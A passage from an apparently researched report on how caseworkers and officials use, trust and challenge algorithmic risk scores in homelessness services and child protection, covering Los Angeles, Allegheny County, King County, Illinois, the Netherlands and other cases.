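Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles allocates housing. Most advised the regional homelessness authority, and the others represented leading service providers. The researchers asked about the existing system and then described an AI model that would place each client in one of three queues: for services only, for short-term rental help, or for permanent supportive housing. The model was trained on past local cases and designed to get as many people as possible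 out of homelessness with the places available. Its projected gain was 2 per cent, or about 300 more people leaving homelessness.

These officials called their data "horrible", "messy" and "really crappy". Several said that clients or case managers inflated VI-SPDAT answers, and one complained that the system records that someone was housed but seldom whether the placement was any good. A model trained on such records would have little reliable information about which kinds of help work.

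Most of them nevertheless welcomed an AI matching tool, as long as people stayed involved in the decisions. None became more negative during the interview, and only one was opposed throughout. They hoped AI would save time for overworked staff and reduce human bias. Several wanted help with more modest tasks, such as finding every vacancy for which a client is eligible or warning a caseworker about a missing form. Mistakes in these tasks are easier to spot than a bad prediction about someone's future.

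One participant described how reliance on a tool can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Case managers make quick judgements under stress and tend to follow guidelines because they think they don't know the full history, so "it's a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". Something close to this happened with the VI-SPDAT. The projected 2 per cent gain also depends on people following the tool, because the researchers calculated it for a decision-maker who always does what the model recommends. They don't know how much of the gain would remain if people used their own judgement, as most participants wanted.

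The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through a contact at the homelessness authority. Two of the researchers had also helped develop the model under discussion. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what these officials worry about than of how many officials elsewhere would welcome AI. They do show that people can distrust a system's data and still want a tool built on it, so an agency's enthusiasm for a tool is not proof that it believes the output.

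Los Angeles has already reduced the role of its score. After the findings on bias and accuracy, the authority stopped ranking people by the VI-SPDAT and now uses it to decide who is eligible for housing, Johnston and colleagues report. Since July 2024 it has also matched people to supportive housing centrally, a job that staff in eight areas used to do. A person with 16 points should no longer come ahead of a person with 12 just because of the score, but the score still excludes anyone below the eligibility cutoff.

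### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

In child protection, one agency's trust in a tool was easier to see, and lasted less than two years. In May 2016 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services began using Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the Florida charity Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. It scored children from 1 to 100 after someone reported suspected abuse to the state hotline. The department wanted to find the children most likely to die or be seriously injured, so that a reviewer could check the investigations of their cases against nine critical practices, according to its *2018 Child Abuse and Neglect Prevention Plan* (2018).

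Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017) reported that the director, George Sheldon, arrived in 2015 with a brief to address child deaths and made the tool central to his plans. Eckerd's contract papers described its record in one Florida county as "remarkable". The department assumed that a method from Florida would work on Illinois's records and that its own staff could act on the results.

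Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes a Chicago Tribune investigation which found that the tool had given more than 4,100 children a 90 per cent or greater probability of death or serious injury within two years. It gave 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100 per cent.

Taken literally, those scores meant that roughly 3,700 of the 4,100 children would be killed or badly hurt. From 2013 to 2018, between 93 and 108 children a year died, from all causes, in families that had been involved with the department in the previous 12 months, according to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2019). That count leaves out serious injuries, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that the department, which had these figures, should have asked what "90 per cent" meant.

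Eckerd Connects later explained that the score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, so it did not mean a 90 per cent chance. The charity admitted that the wording on the department's portal was confusing, and said it had corrected this as soon as someone pointed it out. A worker who believed the label would have been badly misled, even if the underlying model was good.

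Accounts differ widely on how many cases the tool flagged. The inspector general wrote that case managers were told of a risk above 90 per cent in a quarter to a half of the cases analysed. Eckerd said that the 4,100 flagged cases made up less than 3 per cent of more than 150,000. They may have counted different groups of cases, but neither explains the difference. A reviewer could perhaps look again at one case in 35, but if the tool flagged one in three, the alerts gave a busy office hardly any help in deciding where to start.

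Eckerd also said it had advised giving the scores to experienced staff trained on the model, not to frontline caseworkers. In Illinois the alerts went to caseworkers and "alarmed and overwhelmed" them, according to the Tribune. Those workers had little time to respond. In the state's northern region, vacancies had risen from nine in February 2015 to 50 in April 2016, the month before the tool arrived. An investigator with a caseload of 12 had about nine hours for each case, including interviews, travel and court. One manager there offered a $100 gift card to whoever closed the most cases in a month. The inspector general concluded that the analytics project was one of several initiatives that had competed with efforts to control caseloads.

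Meanwhile, the tool missed children who died. Semaj Crosby, who was 17 months old, had not received a high-risk score before she was found dead under a couch at her home in April 2017, after at least ten investigations by the department. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the system contained data-entry errors and often failed to connect a child's case with those of siblings or other adults in the same home. In an account of a toddler's death in the same circumstances, the inspector general also reported that the department's own records did not link many of the household's investigations.

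A caseworker visited that home the day before the toddler was reported missing, and an investigator went there the day of the report. Both saw dirty conditions, but neither recorded an immediate danger. Nothing in the inspector general's account suggests that either relied on a score, so it would be wrong to conclude that the department failed to act because a low score reassured it.

Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the programme in December 2017, saying that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The background, according to The Chronicle of Social Change, also included the flood of alerts, the missed deaths and Sheldon's award of the contract without competitive bidding. Several missed deaths are a serious warning, but they aren't enough to establish a tool's overall accuracy. To measure that, the department would have had to follow the children with high scores and compare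 what happened to them with what happened to everyone else. The department's prevention plan of October 2018 still listed predictive analytics among its resources, ten months after Walker had dropped the tool, so official plans are weak evidence of what an agency uses and weaker evidence of what it believes.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score claims for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The model was trained on earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The authority assumed that past decisions were a sound guide to future errors and that nationality was an acceptable clue.

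Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly treated as fraudsters or ordered to repay large sums, and this became a national scandal. The model can account for only part of the harm. It selected claims for checking, but officials decided what to do next, and for years they read the law as requiring parents to repay everything over small mistakes, such as leaving part of the childcare bill unpaid. A separate anti-fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that had arranged their childcare, which even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented.

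The warnings came early and were mostly about this treatment of parents. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority for cutting off more than 200 families in one such group, and one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Both warnings gave managers good reason to ask how parents came under suspicion, although neither tested the risk model.

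The authority removed nationality from the model in 2018 and stopped using the model in 2020. That July, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of the parents in December, and the government resigned the following month. Legal and political scrutiny over discrimination ended the model, rather than a finding about how often its scores were right.

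Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that officials who received a high-scoring claim got no explanation of why the model had selected it. So they could look through the file for a mistake, but they could not check the reason for the suspicion.

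## What does it cost homeless-services workers to disagree with a score?

Housing workers in Allegheny County, like those Dutch officials, get a score without an explanation, but they have ways to challenge it. Kuo and colleagues give the fullest account of what a challenge involves. They use a pseudonym for the county's tool, the Housing Allocation Algorithm, but their description matches AHA, and in one place they slip and call the backup questionnaire "alt AHA".

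### Asking about an algorithm with comic strips

The researchers wanted detailed criticism from people with no background in AI, some of whom might not read well. They used comicboarding, a design method in which participants respond to an unfinished comic strip. Each of the eight strips covered one stage of an AI system's life, from choosing the problem to gathering feedback after launch. The strip showed a choice the developers had faced, then left a blank panel with a question about what to do. After answering, the participant heard a few anonymous answers from other people in the study, then saw a final panel showing what the county had done.

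Four county workers took part, along with five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless, including five who were homeless at the time. The county workers did street outreach and ran housing assessments every day. Each participant met a researcher alone so that nobody had to criticise the county in front of its staff. The meetings lasted 108 minutes on average.

This method is good at bringing out objections but doesn't reliably show how common they are. The strips invited participants to suggest changes to the design, and participants also heard other people's views. But the researchers recruited the county workers through their supervisor and met them in the county's building, which may have made them less willing to criticize their managers.

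Frontline workers inside and outside the county gave several examples of scores they considered wrong and potentially harmful, and said they often felt powerless to do anything about them. Participants wanted regular chances to comment on the tool, and wanted the county to train workers to judge when to rely on it and when to override it. One non-profit worker thought a person should be responsible for the final decision, after learning to weigh the score against intuition and anything new the client had said. Some participants who had been homeless worried that the county would use the tool as an excuse to avoid slower, more careful enquiries.

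Other complaints were about what happened after the score. A county worker said that some people who scored 10, the highest score, had gone into short-term "rapid" programmes because more places were available there, and that some had traumatic experiences as a result. A worker in that position may agree with the score and still object to the decision. A second assessment would not help, because it could not raise her client's score.

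### A man who scores three

One county worker described a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who had stayed in abandoned houses for two years. He scored 3 on the AHA. Housing goes mostly to single people who score 10, so he had little chance of getting any.

In principle, his worker could run Alt-AHA, the questionnaire. Kuo and colleagues report that the county uses it when workers believe that the first score doesn't reflect a person's vulnerability. But she is the worker who said that staff were "really not supposed to do that".

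The study does not explain why her account differs from the rule. The county may want to keep this option rare because a second assessment can only help a client, so unlimited use would favour clients whose workers ran it most often. But a worker left with the impression that she shouldn't use it must decide whether helping a client is worth going against her managers' wishes.

She also has to find the man, get his cooperation, take him through the questionnaire and record her reason for using it. Another county worker told the researchers that people who are really struggling with their mental health might not realise how vulnerable they are. If that is true of this man, his answers could produce another low score. Under the formula, he would then keep the higher of the two low scores.

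The other route is for the worker to submit a prioritisation request to the county when they believe that neither score reflects someone's vulnerability. Kuo and colleagues report that these requests are rare and depend heavily on the worker's personal advocacy. The worker submitted one for this man. "I have to work really hard to be able to offer this person services," she said. The study does not report who decides such requests, what evidence they look for, how long decisions take or what happened to the man. If the county refused, his score would presumably stand and the worker would have to look for help elsewhere.

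A worker who disagrees with a score can also choose not to challenge it. The same participant said that when a score doesn't qualify someone for anything, she has to tell them so, and "we're both helpless in that situation". That conversation may be painful, but it takes far less time than a request, and the county's files won't show that she disagreed.

All the quotations from county workers about challenging a score come from this one participant. The researchers describe the discouragement as more general, but they recruited only four county workers, all from one field unit. Other teams in the county may have different habits.

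### Flags, meetings and workarounds in King County

Workers in King County, which includes Seattle, had more options, but they were not much easier to use. *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* (Brown, Fyall and colleagues, 2021) examined the county's process for single adults in 2019, using interviews and focus groups with 27 frontline staff, 11 policy leaders and 18 tenants who had found homes through the system. The county then used the VI-SPDAT, and at first people needed 16 or 17 points, the top of the scale, to get priority for permanent supportive housing. One worker had a 70-year-old client, a veteran with an amputated limb and a substance use disorder, who "consistently scored a nine".

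An assessor who thought the veteran's score was wrong could flag it in the county's homelessness database and explain in writing why it should change. This takes relatively little effort for a worker who already knows the client. But staff suspected that nobody acted on the flags, because the clients they flagged did not get priority. That is weak evidence, since most clients never got priority and the researchers did not count how many flags succeeded. Still, a worker who believes her flags are ignored has little reason to keep writing them. In Portland, by contrast, Roberto Rios could put his client's case to a panel and get an answer.

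Staff had more influence at a weekly meeting called case conferencing. An administrator listed the 40 to 50 people with the highest priority, and workers from across the county met to match some of them to vacant homes. The workers nominated clients and described each one's history, needs and preferences. If several nominees wanted the same home, scores from a second assessment, which had more room for written detail, broke the tie. Clients who didn't get a home stayed on the list.

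Staff thought this produced better placements than ranking by score alone. But it did little for someone whose score was much too low, because the meeting discussed only people already near the top. The veteran with nine points was unlikely to be among them, although for a time the county also counted how long and how often people had been homeless, which might have helped him. Staff told the researchers they felt unable to advocate for clients who had not made the list.

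Some workers therefore tried to influence the score during the assessment. One tenant said an assessor had told them that 16 or 17 points would give them a good chance of housing, and the tenant admitted that this had influenced their answers. Some assessors reportedly tested clients repeatedly until they scored high enough. For a worker who is sure that a client deserves priority, a hint during the interview takes much less effort than a written flag and is probably more likely to work. Like the run of 17s in Los Angeles, it also leaves no record that the worker disagreed. If formal challenges are slow and seem useless, some workers are likely to influence the answers instead.

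Housing charities could also bypass the ranking. If a client turned down a home or staff could not find the client in time, the charity could give the home to one of its own clients. The county allowed these "external fills" as a temporary measure. Street outreach workers at agencies without housing could not use them.

Other workers stopped assessing clients they expected to score too low. One assessor said that staff were using the VI-SPDAT "less and less". Skipping the assessment spares clients a painful interview and saves workers pointless effort, but clients who have not been assessed cannot enter the queue.

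King County stopped relying on the VI-SPDAT to set priorities in October 2020 and had removed it from coordinated entry by March 2022. The researchers' account therefore describes how workers dealt with one system in 2019 and contains little information about the county's process today.

### Toronto and San Francisco

Disagreement is easier in Toronto's shelters, where workers' own judgement is part of the assessment. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* draws on interviews with 31 staff and about 60 hours of observing 21. It found that shelter workers class new clients as low, medium or high need, based on both the clients' answers and what the workers see for themselves, and update the intake form as they learn more. If a man who seemed to need little help on Monday tells a worker about his psychosis on Thursday, she can add it to the form without an appeal.

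Less depends on Toronto's classification than on Allegheny County's AHA score. Shelter staff use the classification to judge how much support someone needs, but it does not by itself decide who gets a scarce home. An agency can more easily let workers revise an assessment when raising one client does not push another down a waiting list, so Toronto's example is only a partial guide for Allegheny County.

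Toronto's workers have less freedom to dispute what clients say about themselves. Out of respect for clients, the city trains workers to record answers as given, even when they doubt that the answers are true. One worker recalled a white man, already upset, who said he was Black when asked his race. Answers about identity can affect the city's statistics and can also put someone on a priority waiting list for housing. Shelter workers also can't check what a client told a different organisation, because privacy rules limit them to their own organisation's records.

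San Francisco gives workers much less room to disagree with a score. Unless a clinical review helps, a client who misses the threshold has to wait for a new assessment. Someone who misses it in November and sleeps outside could not be reassessed until May.

Better evidence does not necessarily bring a better score, either. Maria Zavala told The Frisc, for *What's Behind the Slow Overhaul of How SF Moves Homeless People*, that her score fell despite the hospital letters and that workers at Compass blamed the evaluation system. This is only her account, and the score may have fallen for some other reason. But if she is right about the questions, the letters were evidence for something the assessment did not measure.

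### Time

Workers clearly spend time on disputed scores, but none of these studies measured how much. The closest figure is from King County, where case conferencing typically took more than two hours in the middle of the working day. A worker who went every week would have spent over 100 hours a year there, not counting travel and preparation. One staff member estimated that about 90 people were on the invitation list, and about 10 came regularly. Not all of that time went to disputing scores, because the meeting was also the normal way to get a high-scoring client a home.

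Staff also struggled to prepare. They received the list of clients and vacant homes shortly before the meeting, so they could not always find their clients and ask whether they would want a particular home. One participant complained of "drowning in unnecessary meetings".

Workers who challenge a score must also do so on top of a heavy load of ordinary paperwork. A single meeting with a client can involve a new database entry, several consent forms, a housing history, referrals to other services and a case note. A writer for CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, had helped social workers use the VI-SPDAT and a homelessness database. The writer concluded that tools meant to improve care too often made it worse.

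Gathering proof of a person's need takes still more time. Pelle Tracey, a researcher and former social worker, spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre in Philadelphia and interviewed 75 workers, volunteers and people with experience of homelessness. In The Philadelphia Citizen's *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn't Be a Competition*, Tracey explains that even highly vulnerable people may lose priority if they can't document a mental health diagnosis or how long they have been on the street. Some shelters do not contribute to the city database that records stays. People who sleep outside need to meet outreach workers regularly to build up a record, so they have to be in the right place when the workers come by.

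Tracey describes this mainly as a burden on clients. It presumably also adds work for anyone trying to help them, because a worker who thinks a client's file understates his need may first have to get the missing documents. Napa's rule on third-party documents can also take up a second person's time.

### Access to information

Secrecy about scoring makes it harder to work out what is wrong with a score. The Allegheny worker said that the developers had warned her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Yet much of the tool's design was public. The researchers based their comic strips on the county's own technical reports, which were long and made key design decisions hard to find. Someone with a week to read them could have learned things about the tool that the workers using it every day did not know.

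The worker for the man who scored 3 knew that he had been living in abandoned houses. She could not tell from his score whether the county's records lacked that fact, whether the model gave it little weight, or whether he scored low because he had stayed away from hospitals. If the records were incomplete, she could try to correct them. If the model did not account for the kind of danger he was in, correcting the records would not help, and she would need to argue that the tool was a poor guide to his case. Without knowing which explanation was right, she could describe his situation in a prioritisation request but could not say where the score went wrong. Kuo and colleagues document the secrecy, but its effect on whether requests succeed is an inference, because they did not compare requests from workers who understood the model with requests from those who didn't.

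Participants made more specific criticisms once they had seen how the tool worked. One county worker illustrated the proxy problem with a person who stops going to the emergency room after moving into a tent, and whose health has probably worsened. Two non-profit workers said the comic strips had helped them understand the tool and made them more worried about it. Some service providers contacted the county afterwards because they wanted to improve the system.

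Workers had also lost a way to raise problems together. A non-profit worker recalled that, under the old questionnaire, people discussed possible new questions at least once a year. The county held a few sessions to introduce AHA before its launch, but workers remembered no follow-up. If that is right, a worker who notices the same error in several clients' scores has to deal with it one client at a time.

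In King County, staff and some of the system's leaders were unsure who made decisions about it. One policy leader described a delay of at least six months because nobody knew who had the authority to decide. Assessors could not answer clients who asked where they were on the list. A worker with a good argument against a score may be unable to change it if she can't find out who should hear the argument.

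Secrecy can also distort the answers that go into a score. Philadelphia hides how its system works from the people in it, to stop them from gaming it. Tracey found that some people conceal an addiction because they fear it will disqualify them, even though admitting it might have raised their score. Their workers may then have to challenge a low score that the secrecy helped to cause. Tracey suggests letting workers and homeless people describe vulnerability in their own words, which implies that the assessment gives them little opportunity to do so now.

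### Standing with managers

There is less evidence that disagreement damages a worker's standing. Kuo and colleagues report that county workers felt discouraged from using the override routes, but don't say who discouraged them or what would happen to someone who persisted. None of the workers quoted in the Allegheny and King County studies describes a reprimand, a bad appraisal or a lost job over a disputed score, and neither study reports how often workers were punished. These interviews therefore give little direct support to the inference that workers follow scores because they fear discipline.

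Workers can be reluctant to disagree even when they don't expect punishment. In King County, some of the pressure came from other professionals at case conferencing. New staff, people who spoke English as a second language and people who had once been homeless seemed to find it harder to speak up in front of senior staff and more forceful advocates. One participant said that colleagues felt intimidated by the academic tone and "feel like they're being grilled". Others reported that managers had admitted the system was broken and then told them to carry on as before. One of them said of the people in charge, "We speak, but I don't think that they listen."

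Research on this subject is still limited. In *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (2025), Soonavala and Tracey call for a fuller examination of how frontline workers put these systems into practice. Their memo draws on *Intermediation* (2024), Tracey and Patricia Garcia's study of algorithmic ranking in homeless services.

### Emotional strain

Several workers described distress, although disagreement was only one of its causes. A King County worker described a "dulling deadening" feeling from fighting for changes that never happened. Another disliked asking people at encampments personal questions and then leaving them where they were. Staff felt that the interview misled clients into thinking they were on a list for housing, when most had little chance of getting it.

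The CESTTRR researchers in Los Angeles also interviewed service providers one to one about giving the VI-SPDAT. In a set of 20 interviews from the summer of 2021, staff said they struggled to decide whom to assess and when, whether to tell clients their scores, and how to get a score to reflect what they knew about a person. They said the process could be traumatic for them as well as for their clients. Some of that strain would remain even if every worker agreed with every score, because the questions are upsetting.

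Emergency-shelter staff also face vicarious trauma, compassion fatigue and burnout, according to *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025). Researchers would need to compare similar workers with and without scores to find out how much of the strain comes from the scores. A score might even make the job easier for some people, by sparing them the decision about which of two desperate clients gets the only vacancy.

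### Clients whose workers have less time

When challenging a score depends on a worker's effort, a client's chances depend partly on who the worker is. King County staff said clients on the priority list were already more likely to get a home if their case managers had the time and motivation to attend the weekly meeting. Clients were not invited, and if a case manager couldn't go, a supervisor or colleague might speak for the client without knowing what kind of home the client would accept.

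Staff at the meeting also had to stress how badly off their clients were, and one described colleagues competing over which client was missing body parts. Clients could be at a disadvantage if their worker was shy or unwilling to talk about them that way. Some tenants had kept calling service providers or the county's helpline to protect their place on the list. Someone with a severe mental illness and no phone would find that much harder.

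These accounts are consistent, but they are perceptions. Brown and colleagues did not compare how often clients got homes with and without their workers attending, so the size of the difference is unknown. They interviewed only tenants who had got homes, which left out people whose workers had argued for them and lost. In Allegheny County, the unequal effect is an inference from the finding that prioritisation requests overload individual workers. Nobody in that study reported whether busier workers were less likely to make requests for their clients.

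Favouritism was also a problem before scoring. Some King County staff welcomed coordinated entry because referrals had previously depended on connections between providers, which put newer case managers and their clients at a disadvantage. The county could have limited the influence of confident advocates by ending case conferencing and following the ranking strictly. This would have spared workers the weekly meeting but left the veteran's score at nine points.

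## Why do child-protection workers sometimes follow a score they doubt?

Some call screeners and supervisors at Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline told researchers that they had sent investigators to families against their own judgement because they did not want to be seen disagreeing with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) too often. An analytics team there counted how often staff challenged a score and discussed the results at monthly meetings. The interviews with housing workers contain little sign that their managers kept such a count.

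### What the AFST predicts, and who sees the score

The AFST estimates how likely it is that a court will order a child removed from home within two years of a report. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe building the tool's second version from 45,801 records of children whose cases the county had investigated. They had up to 451 facts about each child, family and alleged abuser, drawn from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, behavioural-health and birth records. They used LASSO, the method behind the county's housing tool, to select 126 of these facts. The model's AUC was 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

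Each score from 1 to 20 covers about 5 per cent of the children in the records. A report often names several children, and the screener sees only the highest score among them, so siblings who score 12 and 16 appear as a 16. This helps to explain why 24 per cent of reports fell under the county's high-risk rule in 2019, although scores of 18 to 20 cover about 15 per cent of children.

The score affects only some reports. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which make up about four in five reports and include neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. A screener takes the call, searches the county's records, runs the AFST and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Only the two of them see the score, which the county keeps from investigators so that it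 cannot influence their conclusions about the family.

### From "mandatory screen-in" to high-risk and low-risk protocols

When the AFST went live in August 2016, the software labelled the highest-scoring reports "mandatory screen-ins". Despite the name, supervisors could override the label, and the county recorded and reviewed their overrides. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), supervisors sent 61 per cent of these reports for investigation under the first version. The second version, launched in November 2018, replaced the label with a "high-risk protocol" and added a "low-risk protocol" whose default is to close the report.

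| | August 2016 | November 2018 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate by default | Score of 18 or more on the removal model | Score of 18–20, with a child under 16 | Score of 18–20, with a child under 16 |
| Close by default | No such rule | Score of 1–10, all children 12 or older | Score of 1–12, all children 7 or older |

The April 2024 thresholds come from a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. By then the low-risk rule had become much broader. A report about an eight-year-old with a score of 11 would have had no default in 2018 but would have defaulted to closure in 2024. When either protocol applies, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

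The county's charts show scores from a third version of the tool starting in July 2019. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use in late October 2026 but gave no version number or thresholds. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) also describes the high-risk default. The thresholds may have changed since 2024.

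### Watching the hotline at work

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied the hotline about five years after the tool came into use (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). Over two visits to the office, they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the AFST. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. They interviewed all 13 workers separately, and the 12 recorded interviews averaged about 47 minutes.

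The researchers observed too few decisions to show how often workers followed scores they doubted. Their evidence about pressure comes mainly from the interviews. They left participant codes off some sensitive quotations to protect the speakers, so readers cannot tell whether those quotations come from several people or from one or two.

The workers had specific reasons for doubting scores. One screener thought a score was high mainly because the record included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. Other workers described parents in custody disputes who repeatedly reported each other, building up a history that raised the score whatever the latest call was about. Workers also went against low scores, sending one low-scoring report for investigation because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative who was not in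 the model's data.

Some workers objected to what the score predicted. They saw their job as deciding whether a child was safe now, and a forecast of whether the child would be removed from home within two years did not seem to help with that. One screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, since only the agency could remove a child.

The developers anticipated part of this objection and checked the scores against records from the local children's hospital. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. The model therefore predicts more than the agency's own behaviour. But a higher chance of later injury does not establish that today's call needs an investigator, so a worker can accept the hospital findings and still think the default is wrong.

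### Meetings, written reasons and unwelcome replies

Workers had attended or heard about the monthly meetings where the analytics team discussed overrides of the high-risk default. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure most of the high-risk cases went to investigators. Someone who helps screeners with these decisions said they go along with the default because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

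These workers said they felt pressure to limit their overrides, but they didn't report a written quota, and none of those quoted describes being reprimanded for overriding too often. An unstated limit may still make people cautious, because if they don't know where it is, they can only be sure of staying under it by overriding as little as possible.

Overriding the tool also takes more work than agreeing with it. A supervisor who wants to close a high-risk report must write an explanation, while one who accepts the default doesn't have to. The tool's designers added this step to slow people down and make them reflect. Workers found it tedious and weren't sure that anyone used what they wrote. One supervisor usually received no acknowledgement. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure how long the explanations took, but writing them adds work at a hotline that makes more than 80 decisions a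 day, even if a few sentences seem little to ask when a child's safety is at stake. A worker who thinks nobody reads the explanation sees no benefit from writing it.

When replies did come, workers often found them dismissive, and a few called them hostile. One recalled that commenting on a score had "kind of resulted in just explaining to you why the score is actually right". Some stopped commenting. Workers also said they discussed the tool's faults with each other less than before, and thought they had become less likely to disagree with it. If they are right, a falling override rate at this office could come from discouragement but look like growing confidence in the tool.

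Workers also knew little about how the AFST reached its scores, because its designers withheld details for fear that workers would manipulate the inputs. Workers learned what they could by guessing scores before running the tool, or by running it with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Like the county's housing workers, child-protection workers could not easily say where a score had gone wrong.

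The researchers saw the clearest sign of pressure firsthand. A screener had told them that the AFST had never changed any of the screener's recommendations. They then watched the same person change a recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained. The score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule, so the screener was free to recommend closing the report. This is a single decision, but it suggests that the pressure can affect cases the rule does not cover, and that people may underestimate how much a score affects them, as the pilots in the simulator did.

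### What happens when a supervisor gives way

One supervisor cited truancy as a type of case where high scores seemed wrong. Suppose a school reports a 15-year-old boy for missing classes. His family has dealt with the county for years, so he scores 19, and the screen shows the high-risk protocol. The screener has heard nothing to suggest he is in danger and asks the supervisor whether the case has to go forward.

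The supervisor also doubts the score, but she assigns the case. Closing the report would require her to write an explanation and would add to the overrides discussed at the next monthly meeting. She may also worry about what would happen if she closed the report and the boy later came to harm.

An investigator then visits the boy's home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows up to 60 days for this. The family has to answer questions from an agency that can ask a court to remove a child, although the investigation may also lead to useful help. The investigator has less time for other families and may wonder why this case was assigned, because investigators don't see the score. One supervisor told the researchers that caseworkers had complained about such assignments, which were "tricky" to explain. In the boy's case, the county's data would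 show only that the supervisor had agreed with the tool.

The caseworkers' complaints push supervisors in the other direction. The researchers watched one supervisor close a report with a middling score of 13, partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. A screener thought that following every score would take at least 50 per cent more caseworkers. In practice, the number of investigations grew far less than that. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) found that, for reports where the county had a choice, the chance of investigation rose by only two percentage points after the tool and its related policies came in. Investigations became more common for high-risk children and less common for low-risk ones, as the county wanted, but we can't tell from this how many supervisors agreed with the decisions they made.

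### Compliance without belief

The supervisor in the truancy example gave full weight to the evidence against the default. The score changed her decision, but she still doubts it, so she isn't showing automation bias.

If the county stopped reviewing overrides, a supervisor who had only been complying with the scores would start closing more of these reports, while one who believed them would carry on as before. Kawakami and colleagues had no such comparison, so their evidence for compliance is what workers said about their own motives and the one change of recommendation they saw.

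Workers in the same office also sometimes followed the score because they believed it. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said they used it when they were unsure. One supervisor described an "iffy" report in which a high score decided the outcome. That supervisor had no firm view to set aside, and the county intended the score to be used as extra information. Another worker relied on it more when in a hurry, which could be sensible or could mean considering the other evidence less carefully. In the county's data, all these decisions would look the same as the supervisor's reluctant one about the truant boy.

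Statistics on who follows the scores don't explain why they do. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Newer workers may trust the scores more, feel less able to go against them, or have less experience of their own to draw on.

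Some disagreements are about what the score is for, and in these both sides can be right. The county said supervisors closed so many high-risk reports because many of the children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to staff. It maintained that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, but wrote that it should consider steering them away from child protection and towards support that suited them better. On that view, the score correctly identifies the truant boy as at risk. The supervisor is also right that an investigation is a poor way to help him, but at the hotline she can only investigate or close the report.

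### Colorado and Wisconsin

Workers in Douglas County, Colorado, had similar doubts but rarely deferred to the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworker teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly assigned teams to see or not see a score from 1 to 20. Like the AFST, the score predicted removal within two years. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

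The Colorado teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said, much as the Allegheny workers did, that the algorithm relied too much on a family's history and had too little information about its present circumstances. They did not object to scoring in principle.

Allegheny's defaults and meetings may explain why its workers felt less free, but the two offices also differed in other ways. The Colorado workers decided in groups, where a colleague could back up someone's doubts. Their tool was also new, while Allegheny's staff had had five years to get used to theirs.

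Saxena and colleagues (2021) conducted an ethnographic study of caseworkers at a Wisconsin child-welfare agency whose scoring tools were much simpler than the AFST. In their framework, a decision results from the combination of a worker's discretion, the algorithm and the agency's processes, including the limits set by its rules and resources. Kawakami and colleagues note that workers sometimes found that a tool's recommendation conflicted with their training, so such conflicts can arise even with simple tools. A caseworker may understand a checklist and still have neither the time nor the authority to act on her disagreement with it.

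### The county's case for checking

The county had already considered in its 2019 FAQ whether staff would be afraid to "defy the score". It answered that supervisors had full discretion, and that in the first full year they had investigated only 63 per cent of the reports labelled mandatory. They had also investigated about 30 per cent of the reports with the lowest scores. In 2024 the county added that supervisors regularly override the protocols, but it gave no current rate.

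These figures show that not everyone at the hotline obeyed the tool, but they do not rule out pressure to obey it. If supervisors close 39 of every 100 high-risk reports, they might still have closed some of the other 61 if nobody had been counting. The figures also predate the interviews, in which workers said they had become less willing to disagree.

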